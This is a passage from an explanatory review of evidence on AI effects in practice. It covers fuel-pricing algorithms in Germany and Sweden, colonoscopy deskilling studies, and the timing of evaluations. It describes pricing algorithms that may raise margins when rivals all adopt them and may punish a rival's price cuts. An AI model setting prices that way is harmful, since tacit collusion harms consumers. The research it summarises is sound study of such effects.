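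The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same colleagues put the increase at 28% where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), a summary article with the same title, gives almost 40% for areas with two or three stations that all adopted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the main result that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

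Stations chose whether to adopt the pricing software, and those with better managers might have raised their margins anyway. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands, since a brand's headquarters can help all its stations install the software regardless of conditions at any one station. They still could not tell whether rival stations had bought the same program. If rivals had, the supplier might be using data from both to coordinate their prices, which would call for a different remedy than if two programs were learning separately.

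Evidence from Sweden is less worrying. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on exactly which stations used which software between 2021 and 2023. Margins at stations with AI were somewhat lower on average, though their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. But only a handful of stations used AI, so most of them probably competed with stations that did not, and the German result gives no reason to expect higher margins in that case.

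California's legislators have also responded to algorithmic pricing, with a change to the state's antitrust law that took effect in January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a case in which consumers accuse petrol stations of letting a common algorithm set their prices.

### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

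Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

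| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors' detection rate without it fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Their rate with AI was about three points lower than the rate before the introduction, though that difference could be due to chance. Comparing only the months after the introduction would make it look as if AI had raised detection by about three points.

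Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and became less attentive without it. They add that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, if doctors in those trials had also become worse at unaided examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked unaided in each trial had used AI before.

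The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

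Patients in the later months were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. The largest falls were in the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, so those falls may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

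*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
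| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The margins of error are compatible with a small loss, but they exclude a drop in the odds as large as the one in Poland. Ordinary learning may have hidden some loss among the less experienced doctors, because well over a year passed between the first and last phases. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

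Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skill may have declined only while they were switching between days with and without AI, and would have recovered afterwards. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, makes this explanation less convincing. The hospital it covered had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

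A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could rise while patients became less safe.

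Loss of skill therefore remains possible, but there is little evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

The best evidence on general use comes from American clinics for veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 clinics chosen at random to get AI devices with 97 others that did not have them. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the clinics with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the others. Because whole clinics got the devices, this comparison includes any change in how their doctors worked. But the researchers did not measure how well these doctors would do if the devices failed or the doctors moved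 to a clinic without them.

### How far each study gets towards a settled state

| Study | Period | Comparison | Structural model | Had behaviour settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Eight months around the launch | Workers without the button, and the same market earlier | Not needed for the main results | Probably not, as the callback effect faded after two months |
| Galdin and Silbert | 2021 to 2024, with the model fitted to data from before ChatGPT | A simulated market | Essential | Yes, by assumption |
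| Assad and colleagues | 2016 to 2018 | Areas where one station or neither adopted | None | Unclear, as margins had been higher for only about six months |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months before and three months after | The same clinics earlier | None | Unlikely |

Only Galdin and Silbert describe an equilibrium, which they had to compute. The other researchers observed people who were probably still adjusting. The German study has the strongest comparison of the four, because areas with and without the software faced the same national events. It also comes closest to a full induced equilibrium, since the pricing programs keep learning from sales and prices they have influenced. On Freelancer.com and in the Polish clinics, the researchers studied how people responded to an AI tool but not how the tool's developer responded to them.

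### Too late for one release but useful for the next

These results came far too late to inform decisions about releasing the systems. German stations adopted the software in mid-2017, and the study appeared in a journal in 2024. The Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021, and the study of their doctors appeared online in August 2025. Freelancer.com's button was more than two years old when Cui and colleagues released their paper, and by then applicants had much better tools.

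Part of this delay is unavoidable, since margins in Germany took a year to move. Developers and their customers could shorten the rest by recording the data researchers will need from the start. Assad and colleagues had to guess which stations had adopted, whereas Friberg had a list, and the Polish study lacked data on withdrawal times. A hospital that plans to buy AI could first measure how well its doctors detect disease without it, then keep some days without AI and compare its results with those of a hospital still waiting for the system.

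Past studies can also show developers what to test. A company with new pricing software should test it against rivals that also use it, for at least as long as such programs take to learn. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run pricing programs in simulated markets before release and flag any that keep prices high by punishing a rival's price cuts.

Galdin and Silbert's model needs only data from before ChatGPT, so their method could have produced a forecast in advance. Freelancer.com could have estimated a similar model before launching its button and then checked the forecast against later hiring. It would have had to guess that AI would make letters uninformative, and earlier field studies help most with that guess. The exact numbers from those studies may not carry over, since short coding jobs are a poor guide to how a hospital hires nurses. But a university that still selects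 students by their essays could reasonably expect the essays to become less informative, and start testing other ways to choose before that happens.
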